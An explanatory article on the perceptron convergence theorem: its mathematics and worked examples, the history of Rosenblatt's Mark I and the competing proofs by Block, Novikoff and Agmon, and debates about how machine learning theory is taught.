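# The Perceptron Convergence Theorem, Early Learning Theory, and the Teaching of Machine Learning

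## Linear classifiers and the three questions of learning theory

The perceptron is a method for sorting inputs into two classes, and was one of the first by which a machine learned such a task from examples. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in 1957. A perceptron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class based on whether the total is positive or negative. After each mistake on a training example, a simple rule corrects the weights. Within a few years, several people had proved that if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the rule stops after a finite number of corrections. This result is called the perceptron convergence theorem.

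Learning theory, the mathematical study of when and why learning from examples succeeds, grew partly out of the perceptron convergence theorem. The multilayer neural networks behind present-day artificial intelligence descend from the perceptron, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for them as people train and use them in practice. In response, many university courses now spend more time on how to train and test networks than on what can be proved about them.

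### Linear classifiers

The graduate textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines an example as a pair made up of an instance, which is a list of numbers describing an object, and a label, which is the right answer for that object. With two classes, the labels are usually +1 and −1. Rosenblatt's machine read images of 20 by 20 pixels, so each instance was a list of 400 numbers.

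If each instance consists of two numbers, we can plot the data on graph paper. Suppose three points have the label +1, at (3, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 4), and three have the label −1, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The positive points lie above and to the right of the negative ones, so a straight line can separate them. One such line contains all the points whose coordinates add up to 3.5. The classifier then labels a new point +1 if its coordinates add up to more than 3.5, and −1 if they add up to less.

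This is a linear classifier with weights 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3.5. In general there is one weight for each input. The weights together form the weight vector w, and the classifier computes the weighted sum

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and outputs +1 if the sum exceeds the threshold, −1 otherwise. The points where the sum exactly equals the threshold form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in more. Labelled examples are linearly separable if some boundary of this kind has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other.

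Most proofs remove the threshold by giving every instance an extra input that always equals 1, with a weight equal to minus the threshold. The point (3, 2) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the weights (1, 1) with threshold 3.5 become (1, 1, −3.5). The prediction then depends only on the sign of the weighted sum, and an example with label y is on the correct side exactly when y(w · x) is positive.

Some separable datasets leave more room for the boundary than others. The margin measures this room. For a weight vector w that separates a dataset S, it is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example:

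γ(S, w) = minᵢ |w · xᵢ| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The division is necessary because doubling every weight doubles every sum and leaves the boundary where it was. The margin of the dataset itself is the largest value that any separating weight vector achieves:

γ(S) = max_w γ(S, w)

On the graph paper, the line at 3.5 is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, from each of the points (1, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), and no other separating line has a larger margin. A line at 2.5 also separates the points but passes within 0.36 of (1, 1). The extra-input trick adds a third weight, which makes the length of the weight vector √14.25, or about 3.77, and reduces the margin of the line at 3.5 to about 0.40. The margin in a theorem therefore depends on whether the data include the extra input. In the convergence theorem, the maximum number of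 corrections falls as the margin grows relative to the size of the instances.

### Representation, optimization, generalization

Hardt and Recht divide the problem of learning from labelled examples into three questions. Representation concerns whether the chosen family of classifiers contains a good one, optimization whether training will find it, and generalization whether the trained classifier will also work on new examples. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) points out that a trained network is useful only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

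The parity function illustrates a failure of representation. Its inputs are all +1 or −1, and its value is their product, so it equals +1 when an even number of inputs are −1. With two inputs, the four cases are the corners of a square. The positive corners, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), are at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the negative corners are at the ends of the other. No line separates the positive corners from the negative ones. For any weights, the sums at the two positive corners are w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂, which add up to zero, so both can exceed the threshold only if it is below zero. The sums at the two negative corners also add up to zero, so both can stay at or below the threshold only if it is zero or more. No threshold meets both conditions, so no amount of training can make a linear classifier on these two inputs compute parity.

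A hidden layer, a row of intermediate units between the inputs and the output, removes this obstacle. By the universal approximation theorem, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired, provided they have enough units. The number needed can be very large. Zhao works through a construction in which about ten units are enough to approximate a function of one variable on the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.1, if its slope never exceeds 1. Cutting up a ten-dimensional cube in the same way takes about ten billion cells. Other constructions need fewer units for some kinds of function, but a theorem of this type establishes only that suitable weights exist and gives no method for finding them.

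A small network can compute parity, but the standard training method can fail to learn it. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, studied parity over k of a network's inputs. One hidden layer with k + 1 units can compute it exactly, because parity depends only on the sum of the k relevant inputs, which takes only k + 1 values. They considered gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. Their version starts from random weights and adds a little random noise at each step. They scored the network by its average agreement with parity, so that a perfect copy scores 1 and a network that always outputs zero scores 0. Unless some quantity such as the number of steps or units is exponentially large in k, the score almost certainly ends up within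 e^(−k/18) of zero. At nearly every random setting of the weights, the slope is so slight that the noise swamps it, and the weights move almost at random.

The constants in the proof are so large that, with starting weights of unit variance and a hidden layer just wide enough to represent parity, the theorem only begins to apply at more than a thousand relevant inputs. But Shoshani and Shamir also cite experiments in which gradient methods failed on parity at much smaller sizes. These failures are not due to a lack of information in the examples, since Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can recover the relevant inputs from a number of examples roughly proportional to the total number of inputs. On the representation question, then, the network can express parity, but on the optimization question, this training method fails to learn it. This cannot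 happen with a linear classifier trained by the perceptron rule, because the convergence theorem guarantees that the rule will separate the examples if they are separable.

A classifier can fit its training examples perfectly and still be useless for predicting new ones. Suppose we record 1,000 unrelated measurements of each of 100 people and label each person +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A weight vector reproduces the labels if it satisfies 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so, barring exact coincidences among the measurements, one exists for every possible set of tosses. The examples are therefore linearly separable, and the perceptron rule will find a boundary that classifies all 100 correctly. But a new person's label depends on a fresh coin toss, so the classifier has a 50% chance of predicting it correctly.

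A model like this, with more adjustable weights than training examples, is overparameterized. Such a model can fail completely on new data, as the coin tosses show, but many overparameterized networks have predicted very well on real tasks. Explaining why became one of the main problems of learning theory.

### Training error, test error and the common source

The training error of a classifier f is the fraction of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. Writing R_S(f) for the training error on a dataset S and R(f) for the risk, Hardt and Recht start from an identity that is true of any two numbers:

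R(f) = R_S(f) + [R(f) − R_S(f)]

This simple decomposition separates optimization from generalization. Optimization reduces the first term, the training error. The term in brackets is the generalization gap. In the coin-toss example, the training error is zero and the risk is one half, so the gap accounts for the entire risk. A small gap is not enough either, because a classifier that gives the same output for every input has a negligible gap but is almost always useless.

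Nobody can compute the risk directly, because it concerns examples that nobody has seen yet. Practitioners instead estimate it by setting aside some of the labelled examples as a test set, training on the rest, and then counting the classifier's mistakes on the test set. The test error is an unbiased estimate of the risk. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh express this as an equation in which a fixed classifier's test error, averaged over all the test sets one might have drawn, equals its error on fresh data. Training error is not an unbiased estimate after training, because the procedure selected the classifier for doing well on the training examples.

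A test set does not need to be enormous. If the true error rate is 10 percent, the test error on 1,000 examples will typically be off by about one percentage point. This calculation does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies equally to a perceptron and to a network that nobody can analyse. The classifier must be fixed before the test, however, because repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its test score is a form of training on the test set.

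It also requires that the training and test examples be drawn independently from a single probability distribution, an assumption textbooks call "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Hardt and Recht illustrate it with a survey that picks voters uniformly at random from the whole American electorate. Even in such a survey, some people cannot be reached and others refuse to answer, and it is hard to say what a random sample of spoken English sentences would be. Zhao calls the common source a mathematical idealization. Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, argue that no such true distributions exist, and that talking as if they did is harmful in social settings because it obscures the choices made by whoever builds the system. They propose reasoning about actual populations instead, which they say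 leaves classical learning theory almost unchanged. If so, the step that needs care is going from a theorem to a claim about a particular school or hospital.

The convergence theorem concerns a given list of examples and does not assume that new examples will come from the same source. A generalization bound, a theorem that limits the error on new examples, needs either that assumption or some other stated link between old and new data. When spammers change their wording, a bound or test score from last year is a poor guide to how well a spam filter will work this year.

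### Two meanings of "teaching lagged"

The complaint that machine learning teaching has lagged can mean two things, and evidence for one does not support the other.

Machine learning instructors sometimes teach methods that no theory explains. In a fall 2024 deep learning course published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer told students that deep networks seem to work much better than classical theory would predict, and said of the reason, "We don't actually know." In another lecture in the series, the lecturer gave practical advice on training and described it as anecdotes from personal experience. None of this was false, and there was no finished theory to teach instead. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about getting one, but they concede that practitioners still train networks by methods found largely through trial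 and error and that theory plays little part in daily work. Hardt and Recht raise a separate objection, that many machine learning courses leave out existing theory by dropping proofs altogether, while theoretical courses tend to neglect datasets and testing.

The complaint can also mean that instructors kept teaching theory after practice had contradicted its advice. The usual example is the bias–variance tradeoff. Bias is the gap between the truth and a model's average prediction over all the training sets it might have received. Variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to another. Students are usually taught that making a model larger lowers bias and raises variance, so test error first falls and then rises, and a medium-sized model is best. Neal's master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update* (2019), lists seven textbooks that present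 the tradeoff. Neal measured bias and variance in neural networks and found that both could fall as the networks got wider. The tradeoff does hold for some other methods, such as predicting from an example's nearest neighbours, so Neal asked textbooks and courses to keep teaching it but stop presenting it as universal.

In *Some Thoughts on Teaching Machine Learning post-ChatGPT*, written about three years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Belkin recalls that overfitting and the bias–variance tradeoff became hard to teach in the 2010s. The successful networks of the time worked well despite going against the standard warnings, and the resulting lessons were muddled. By the early 2020s, researchers including Belkin had worked out enough new theory to give an interested student a basic picture without being misleading. Language models that learn a wide range of abilities by predicting the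 next word then appeared, and Belkin writes that there is again little understanding of them to pass on.

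## Rosenblatt's perceptron and the successive proofs that it learns, 1957–1963

Rosenblatt meant the perceptron as a model of the brain. In *Psychological Review*, Rosenblatt (1958) contrasted two theories of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded records of what it has perceived. In the second, it may never record images at all, and instead retains new connections between centres of activity. The perceptron follows the second. A perceptron trained to recognize the letter E contains only a set of connection strengths, with no picture of an E.

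The work took place at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, as Project PARA (Perceiving and Recognizing Automaton). Rosenblatt wrote in the laboratory's *Research Trends* that the project had been going for more than a year when the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, began to support it in July 1957. At first the perceptron was only a program on an IBM 704, a large computer of the time. The team then built a machine, the Mark I Perceptron.

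### The Mark I

The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes three layers of units. The first consisted of 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid, mounted where the film would go in a camera. A sensor that received enough light switched on and sent out +24 volts on some wires and −24 volts on others.

These wires led to 512 association units. Each unit added up the voltages it received and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. A program on the IBM 704 chose the wiring pseudo-randomly, to avoid building in a preference for any particular pattern, and gave each unit at most 15 positive and 15 negative connections. Training did not change this wiring, and experimenters could not change it often because rewiring was slow and wore out the sockets.

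The adjustable weights lay between the association units and the eight response units. Each of the 512 association units had a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob, which a small electric motor could turn. The knob's position set the voltage, from −11 to +11 volts, that the unit passed on when active. These knob positions were the machine's entire memory. A response unit added up the voltages from the active association units connected to it and output 1 if the total exceeded a threshold of a few millivolts, and 0 otherwise.

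Each response unit was therefore a linear classifier of the on-off states of the association units, not of the 400 points of the image, so whether two sets of pictures were linearly separable for the machine depended on its random wiring. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1961) proved that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible image can sort the images in any way, given suitable weights. With 400 on-off points, that would take 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a number with 121 digits, and Rosenblatt called the construction "clearly uneconomical". He also proved that when there are more patterns than association units, no weights can produce at least one way of sorting the patterns. The Mark I had 512 association units, so this limit applied from 513 patterns.

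To train the machine by error correction, the operator showed it a picture, pressed a button and read the answer from the response lights. If a response unit was wrong, the operator flipped a switch that sent a voltage back to the motors of the association units active at that moment. The motors turned the knobs of those association units down if the response unit had answered 1 instead of 0, and up if it had answered 0 instead of 1. The operator checked the answer every few seconds and flipped the switch back once it was right. At full voltage the motors turned only about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute, but the response threshold was so low that a slight turn could be enough to correct the answer.

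The manual also describes "forced learning", in which the operator set the right answer and the machine strengthened it whether or not it would have made a mistake, and "spontaneous learning", in which the machine strengthened its own answers. The convergence theorem applies to neither. Rosenblatt showed that procedures that change the weights by the same amount after right and wrong answers may fail to reach a solution, and may move away from one they have reached. The theorem also assumes that the weights can grow as large as necessary, but the knobs on the Mark I stopped at 11 volts.

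### Demonstrations and publicity

Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research announced the project at a press conference in 1958, before the Mark I existed. They demonstrated the IBM 704 perceptron program, whose task was to distinguish cards with squares on the left half from cards with squares on the right.

The newspapers reported much more than this. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) preserve some of the claims in *perceptron*, a book of poems made partly from press cuttings. An article headlined "New Navy Device Learns by Doing" described the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see and write, call people by name and be conscious of its existence. Other fragments describe it telling Wagner from Mozart and beagles from collies. A Tulsa newspaper printed the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", which Rosenblatt quoted with some bitterness in the preface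 to the 1962 edition of *Principles of Neurodynamics*. He compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

Rosenblatt was partly responsible for the high expectations. In his funding proposal of January 1957, he wrote that such devices would eventually form concepts, translate languages and collate military intelligence. When *The New Yorker* asked him in 1958 what the perceptron could not do, he named love, hope and despair, which he summed up as "human nature."

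The early experiments were much more modest. The abstract of Rosenblatt's *Perceptron Simulation Experiments* (1960) describes simulations run on the IBM 704 since 1957. In the trials below, a simulated perceptron sorted images into two classes, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

| Task | Variation in the images | Association units | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square or circle | Position and rotation | 500 | 10,000 | 99.8% |
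| Square or diamond | Position | 1,000 | 60 | 100% |
| X or E | Position, rotation up to 30° | 1,000 | 20 | 100% |
| X or E | Position, any rotation | 1,000 | 60 | 90% |
| E or F | Position | 1,000 | 60 | Over 80% |

The Mark I cannot have produced most of these results, because it had only 512 association units, though later accounts sometimes credit them to it. The results are respectable for 1960, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the letters could be rotated freely, even with three times as many training images. Telling E from F, which differ by one stroke, was harder still.

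The laboratory demonstrated the Mark I itself to the press on June 23, 1960, according to the entry for the *MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960* in SNAC, an online archive catalogue. *The Perceptron's Fall*, a secondhand history from KubeDojo, reports that the machine recognized the 26 letters of the alphabet after about 40 exposures to each, or roughly 1,000 in all. The machine had enough outputs for this, since five response units have 32 combinations of 0 and 1. It is hard to say how impressive the result was without knowing how much the letters varied or whether the test used new images.

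By 1963, at least one group of users was using the perceptron only for the final recognition step in automated image recognition. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron*, on a briefing of March 22 that year, records that other systems were being developed to detect objects, isolate them and put them into a standard form. Most of the effort was going into these earlier steps.

### A theorem with many proofs

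Rosenblatt blamed the hostile reception of his work partly on the press, partly on people who mistook a brain model for an engineering project, and partly on "the admitted lack of mathematical rigor in preliminary reports". One example was the convergence theorem, which first appeared in a report by Rosenblatt, almost certainly the 66-page *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Procedures in Simple Perceptrons* of February 1960. In a footnote written about a year later, he conceded that his original treatment had been "insufficient to prove the theorem in a rigorous fashion".

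The same footnote credits later versions to "Block, Joseph, Kesten, and others". According to the preface of *Principles of Neurodynamics*, R. D. Joseph and H. D. Block contributed so much to the book that they deserved to be co-authors of several chapters. Joseph's version probably appeared in Project PARA memoranda 12 and 13, dated May and July 1960. If so, the repair began within three months of the original report. H. Kesten found an alternative limit on the number of corrections.

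By March 1961 Rosenblatt had a new proof, which he said owed much to all three. The theorem holds for any starting weights and any order of patterns, as long as each pattern keeps recurring. Each correction can be a fixed size or just large enough to correct the answer. The proof also gives an upper limit on the number of corrections, though Rosenblatt warned that his limit and Kesten's were "generally quite poor" as estimates of the actual number.

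The useful part of a convergence proof is the limit on the number of corrections, since even random corrections can reach a solution in finite time. Rosenblatt also considered a perceptron that, after each mistake, adjusts its weights in the right or wrong direction at random. If the weights have finitely many possible settings and a solution is reachable, this perceptron will eventually find one with probability 1, because it keeps changing its weights until it does.

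Meanwhile Seymour Papert, a mathematician who later wrote a famous critique of perceptrons with Marvin Minsky, had proposed a shorter argument for a slightly modified rule. In a footnote, Rosenblatt called it an interesting alternative, but said that it contained "several logical errors", which he did not specify, and that fixing them would make it longer. The errata list in the 1962 edition corrects a semicolon in the footnote but does not change the criticism.

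In January 1962 Block published "The Perceptron: A Model for Brain Functioning" in *Reviews of Modern Physics*. The paper gave a proof and precise definitions that connected Rosenblatt's terms, such as stimuli and associators, to a purely mathematical statement. Three months later Albert Novikoff of the Stanford Research Institute gave a talk at a symposium in Brooklyn, and the institute issued the talk as a report in January 1963.

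Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, describes the theorem as one of the most often re-proved results in the field. He writes that the early statements of it were "somewhat cloudy" and at one time made "reasonable men" doubt that it was true. The later ones were clear but used "more print than is strictly necessary". Novikoff wanted a proof that was "as short a line as can be drawn from hypotheses to conclusion", and his takes about two pages. It shows that a lower and an upper limit on the length of the weight vector would eventually contradict each other if the corrections never stopped.

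The new proof was also more general. Earlier proofs had relied on the structure of Rosenblatt's perceptron, with its layer of association units, while Novikoff's works for any single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Novikoff's argument also implies a limit on the number of corrections that, unlike Rosenblatt's, does not include the number of patterns. Adding patterns therefore leaves Novikoff's limit unchanged, provided they are no larger than the others and no closer to the boundary.

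Novikoff hoped his version would end the "already lengthy process of successive refinements". *The geometry of convergence of simple perceptrons* (1963) appeared in a mathematics journal the same year.

### The relaxation method

After finishing the work, Novikoff learned that the mathematician Shmuel Agmon had studied similar correction procedures years earlier, with no learning machine in mind. Agmon published his paper on the "relaxation method" in 1954, but the result is older. *Solving linear algebraic equations can be interesting* (Forsythe, 1953) cites a 23-page typescript of it from the US National Bureau of Standards, dated 1951.

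Agmon's problem was to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Training a perceptron is a problem of this kind, where the unknown numbers are the weights and each example gives one inequality, y(w · x) > 0. Each inequality confines the solution to one side of a hyperplane in weight space.

Motzkin and Schoenberg (1954) set out the procedure in *The Relaxation Method for Linear Inequalities*. It starts at any point. If that point violates any of the inequalities, the procedure moves it straight toward the boundary of the permitted region that is furthest away. The length of the move is the distance to that boundary times a fixed factor λ between 0 and 2. With λ = 1, the point lands on the boundary, and with λ = 2, it lands at its mirror image across the boundary. The procedure then repeats from the new point.

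Suppose the weights are (−1, 0) and the example (3, 4) has the label +1. The weighted sum is −3, so the answer is wrong. Relaxation with λ = 1 changes the weights to (−0.64, 0.48), which makes the sum exactly zero. With λ = 2 they become (−0.28, 0.96), and the sum is +3. The perceptron rule adds the example to the weights, which gives (2, 4) and a sum of 22. It would make the same correction if the original sum had been −0.01 or −300, and with −300 the answer would still be wrong afterwards.

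The perceptron rule also corrects whichever mistake comes up next, while relaxation as Agmon, Motzkin and Schoenberg studied it has to check every inequality to find the worst one. This second difference is not essential, since the version of relaxation in *Parallel Optimization* (2026) takes the inequalities in a fixed rotation.

The guarantees differ too. Agmon proved that for λ below 2, the procedure either stops at a solution or goes on forever, approaching a point on the edge of the solution region. For the perceptron problem, the weights at that point can all be zero, which is useless as a classifier. Motzkin and Schoenberg's main contribution was to prove that for λ = 2, the procedure always stops after finitely many steps, as long as the solution region is not confined to a hyperplane.

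But Agmon's method also has a finite guarantee if we require every y(w · x) to be at least 1 instead of merely positive. If the examples are separable, some weights meet this stricter requirement, because any separating weights can be scaled up until they do. Agmon's procedure then approaches weights for which every y(w · x) is at least 1, so after finitely many steps every y(w · x) is above zero and every example is on the correct side. A method with a proof that it finds a separating boundary in finitely many steps was therefore, in effect, available by 1951.

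Novikoff noted that none of Agmon's procedures was identical to the one in his own theorem, which is true of fixed-size corrections. The other kind of correction in Rosenblatt's 1961 theorem is much closer to Agmon's. It is just large enough to bring the weighted sum to a chosen level on the correct side of zero, which is the relaxation step with λ = 1, aimed at a slightly shifted boundary. The Mark I's operator did something similar by hand, holding the switch until the answer was correct.

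### Who deserves the credit

Rosenblatt deserves credit for the learning rule and the first statement of the theorem, but by his own account he did not give the first rigorous proof. That proof existed by March 1961, more than a year before Novikoff's talk. Judging by the dates, Joseph has the best claim to having found it, if his 1960 memoranda contain a complete proof, but Rosenblatt's footnote does not separate Joseph's contribution from those of Block and Kesten.

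The evidence that Papert had a short convergence proof before Novikoff is conflicting and comes from interested parties. Hardt and Recht report that Minsky and Papert, in their book, traced a simple analysis of convergence to Papert's 1961 paper. Rosenblatt, whose proof Papert was trying to shorten, thought Papert's argument was faulty but repairable. Novikoff cited Rosenblatt, Joseph and Block, but not Papert. Papert probably had the idea of a short proof before Novikoff, but someone would have to check the 1961 argument to establish that he had the proof itself.

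Hardt and Recht describe Block's convergence proof as more complicated than Novikoff's, but Orabona, in *Online Learning* (2019), calls both simple and Novikoff's the cleanest. Orabona suggests that people still use this particular perceptron, one of a family that Rosenblatt proposed, because of these proofs. He adds that many others seem to have proved convergence before Block and Novikoff.

Recent writers often mention only Novikoff. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), for example, attributes to him, with the date 1962, the theorem that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest example and γ is the margin. Novikoff's report proves only that the corrections must end. It does not state this bound, although the bound follows from its two inequalities in a few lines. Textbooks still use Novikoff's proof, so the name "Novikoff's theorem" is fair in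 that respect, but he presented the theorem as Rosenblatt's.

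## The convergence theorem and its proof

In its modern form, the convergence theorem bounds the number of mistakes that the perceptron rule can make on linearly separable examples. The bound depends only on the length of the longest example and the margin. The proof is short and uses little more than the expansion of a square.

### The perceptron rule

The weights start at zero, and the rule takes the examples one at a time. For an instance x with label y, it computes the weighted sum w · x. If the sum has the same sign as the label, the weights stay as they are. Otherwise the rule adds the label times the instance to the weights:

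w ← w + yx

A sum of exactly zero counts as a mistake for either label, so the very first example always causes a correction.

Multiplying each instance by its label in advance makes the algebra simpler. The instance (1, −2) with the label −1, for example, becomes (−1, 2). If z stands for yx, the answer is right when w · z is positive, and a correction adds z to the weights. Afterwards the sum for the same example is

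(w + z) · z = w · z + ‖z‖²

The correction moves the sum in the right direction by the squared length of the example. But that may not be far enough to classify the example correctly, and the correction may cause errors on other examples, so it is not obvious that the corrections ever end.

The six points on graph paper from the first section, with the extra input 1 added to each, show the rule at work. Suppose the rule goes through the positive points (3, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 4), then the negative points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and then starts again. It makes eight corrections:

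| Correction | Point | Label | Sum before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | +1 | 0 | (3, 2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 3 | (3, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | −1 | 3 | (2, 1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | (1, 0, −2) |
| 5 | (2, 3) | +1 | 0 | (3, 3, −1) |
| 6 | (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | (3, 2, −2) |
| 7 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | (2, 2, −3) |
| 8 | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | (1, 1, −4) |

The third pass produces no mistakes. The final boundary is the line where the coordinates add up to 4. It separates the points but passes within 0.71 of two of them, whereas the line where the coordinates add up to 3.5 stays at least 1.06 away from every point.

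If the negative points come first, the rule makes 12 corrections and ends with a different line, 2x₁ + x₂ = 6, which passes within 0.45 of the point (2, 3). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees a separating boundary but not the best one, and that the result depends heavily on the order of the examples and the starting weights.

### The proof

The theorem has two conditions. No example is longer than R, and some weight vector u of length 1 satisfies u · z ≥ γ for every example, where γ is greater than zero. The rule then makes at most

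R²/γ²

mistakes, however long the sequence of examples. The largest possible γ gives the lowest limit, and it is the margin of the dataset.

The first step of the proof looks at how far the weights have moved in the good direction, u. Each correction adds some z to the weights and so adds u · z, which is at least γ, to u · w. After M corrections, u · w is at least Mγ. A vector is at least as long as its extent in any one direction, so

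‖w‖ ≥ u · w ≥ Mγ

The second step limits the length from above. A correction changes the squared length to

‖w + z‖² = ‖w‖² + 2(w · z) + ‖z‖²

The rule corrects the weights only after a mistake, when w · z is zero or negative, so the middle term cannot add to the length. The last term is at most R². After M corrections, therefore,

‖w‖² ≤ MR²

In the third step, squaring the first limit and combining it with the second gives M²γ² ≤ ‖w‖² ≤ MR². Dividing the outer terms by Mγ² leaves M ≤ R²/γ².

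The length of the weight vector must grow at least in proportion to the number of mistakes, but no faster than the square root of that number. Suppose R is 1 and γ is 0.1. After 25 mistakes, the length is between 2.5 and 5. After 100, it must be exactly 10. After 121, it would have to be at least 12.1 and at most 11, which is impossible.

Only the first step of the proof uses separability, and only the second uses the fact that each correction follows a mistake. The second step fails for "forced learning" on the Mark I because that procedure also strengthened correct answers. In that case w · z can be positive, so the length of w can grow as fast as the number of changes.

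Mohri and Rostamizadeh give essentially this proof in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*. In *Online Learning*, Orabona scales the separating vector u so that u · z is at least 1 for every example. The margin is then 1/‖u‖, and the same bound becomes R²‖u‖².

Kakade, in *Proof of the Perceptron Mistake Lemma*, a note for a university course, takes another route and measures how far the weights are from a good separator. Suppose that no example is longer than 1 and that a vector w* satisfies w* · z ≥ 1 for every example. After a correction, the squared distance to w* is

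‖w + z − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + 2(w · z) − 2(w* · z) + ‖z‖²

The second term on the right is at most 0, the third is at most −2, and the last is at most 1. Each mistake therefore reduces the squared distance by at least 1. The squared distance starts at ‖w*‖² and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most ‖w*‖² mistakes, which is again 1/γ². This version of the proof shows the similarity to the relaxation method, in which each move also brings the point closer to the solutions.

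### Two worked examples

A training set might contain two examples that become (2, 1) and (−1, 2) when multiplied by their labels. The weights start at (0, 0), so the first sum is 0, which counts as a mistake, and the weights become (2, 1). The second sum is −2 + 2 = 0, another mistake, so the weights become (1, 3). Both sums are now 5, so the rule stops after two mistakes.

Both examples have a squared length of 5. They are perpendicular, so the best direction lies halfway between them, along (1, 3). The margin γ is 5/√10, its square is 2.5, and the bound is 5/2.5 = 2. The rule makes two mistakes, the most the theorem allows. Every inequality in the proof holds with equality here. Each correction adds exactly γ in the best direction, and w · z is zero both times, so the squared length of w grows by the full 5.

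With (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), the first correction makes the weights (1, 0.1). The second sum is then −1 + 0.01 = −0.99, so the rule corrects again and the weights become (0, 0.2). Both sums are now 0.02, which is barely positive but enough, so the rule again finishes after two mistakes.

The bound is much higher this time. The best direction is straight up, and both examples reach only 0.1 in that direction, so the margin is 0.1. Each example has a squared length of 1.01, so the bound is 1.01/0.01 = 101. The second correction almost cancelled the first and left the weights with a squared length of 0.04, far below the limit of 2.02 given by the second step of the proof. The difference comes from the negative term 2(w · z), which was −1.98 here and is left out of that limit.

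The six points on graph paper look like a case between these extremes, but the bound is loose for them too. With the extra input, R² is 33 and the margin is about 0.40, which gives a limit of 209 mistakes. The rule made 8 or 12, depending on the order of the points.

### Novikoff's version

Novikoff stated the theorem for any starting weights and for a threshold θ, where the rule corrects the weights whenever w · z is θ or less. It therefore also corrects some right answers. His lower limit says that the squared length eventually exceeds a constant times n², where n is the number of corrections. His upper limit is

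‖w‖² ≤ ‖v₀‖² + (2θ + R²)n

where v₀ is the vector of starting weights. The term 2θ appears because w · z can now be as large as θ when the rule makes a correction. If the weights start at zero, the third step of the proof gives at most (R² + 2θ)/γ² corrections, and setting θ to zero gives the modern bound.

Bad starting weights can add many corrections. Suppose a single example has a single input, 1, and the weight starts at −100. Each correction adds 1, so the rule needs 101 corrections to make the sum positive, compared with one if the weight starts at zero.

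Like Rosenblatt, Novikoff required every example to keep recurring in the training sequence. He remarked that the number of corrections is finite even without this condition, which is needed only to ensure that the final weights classify every example correctly. Without it, the sequence might never return to an example that the weights misclassify after the last correction. Going through a finite list repeatedly satisfies the condition. If training stops after the first pass with no mistakes, every earlier pass contains at least one, so there are at most R²/γ² + 1 passes.

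Novikoff added a continuous analogue that he thought might seem more intuitive. It replaces the jumping weights with a point that moves smoothly through space. The point's velocity always has a component of at least C in some fixed direction, so if it starts at the origin, it is at least Ct away after time t. The dot product of its velocity and position never exceeds θ, so its squared distance from the origin grows by at most 2θ per unit of time, and its distance is at most √(2θt). Together, the two bounds on distance imply that the motion cannot last longer than 2θ/C². Novikoff compared this with the familiar fact that a point whose velocity is always perpendicular to its position stays on a sphere. His condition lets the point move outward, but only slowly. This version has no R² because in the perceptron that term comes from the size of the jumps.

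### Why the bound cannot be lower

The rule made two mistakes where the theorem allowed 101, but no smaller limit on mistakes based only on R and γ can be true. Take d perpendicular vectors of length 1, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) when d is 3, all with the label +1. The best direction gives each input the same weight, 1/√d, so the margin is 1/√d and the bound is d. The rule starts with every weight at zero, so the first vector's sum is zero, which counts as a mistake. Each later vector is perpendicular to all those before it, so its sum is also zero, and the rule makes d mistakes in total. With 100 such vectors, the margin is 0.1 and the rule makes 100 mistakes.

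These mistakes all come from counting a sum of zero as wrong, but an opponent who chooses the labels can force just as many on any deterministic learner. The opponent shows the d vectors one at a time, waits for each answer and declares the opposite label correct, so the learner makes d mistakes. Whatever the labels, some direction separates the examples with a margin of 1/√d, so they still satisfy the theorem's margin assumption. If coin tosses decide the labels, even a learner that answers at random will be wrong half the time on average. In the worst case, then, no other method can reduce the number of mistakes by more than half.

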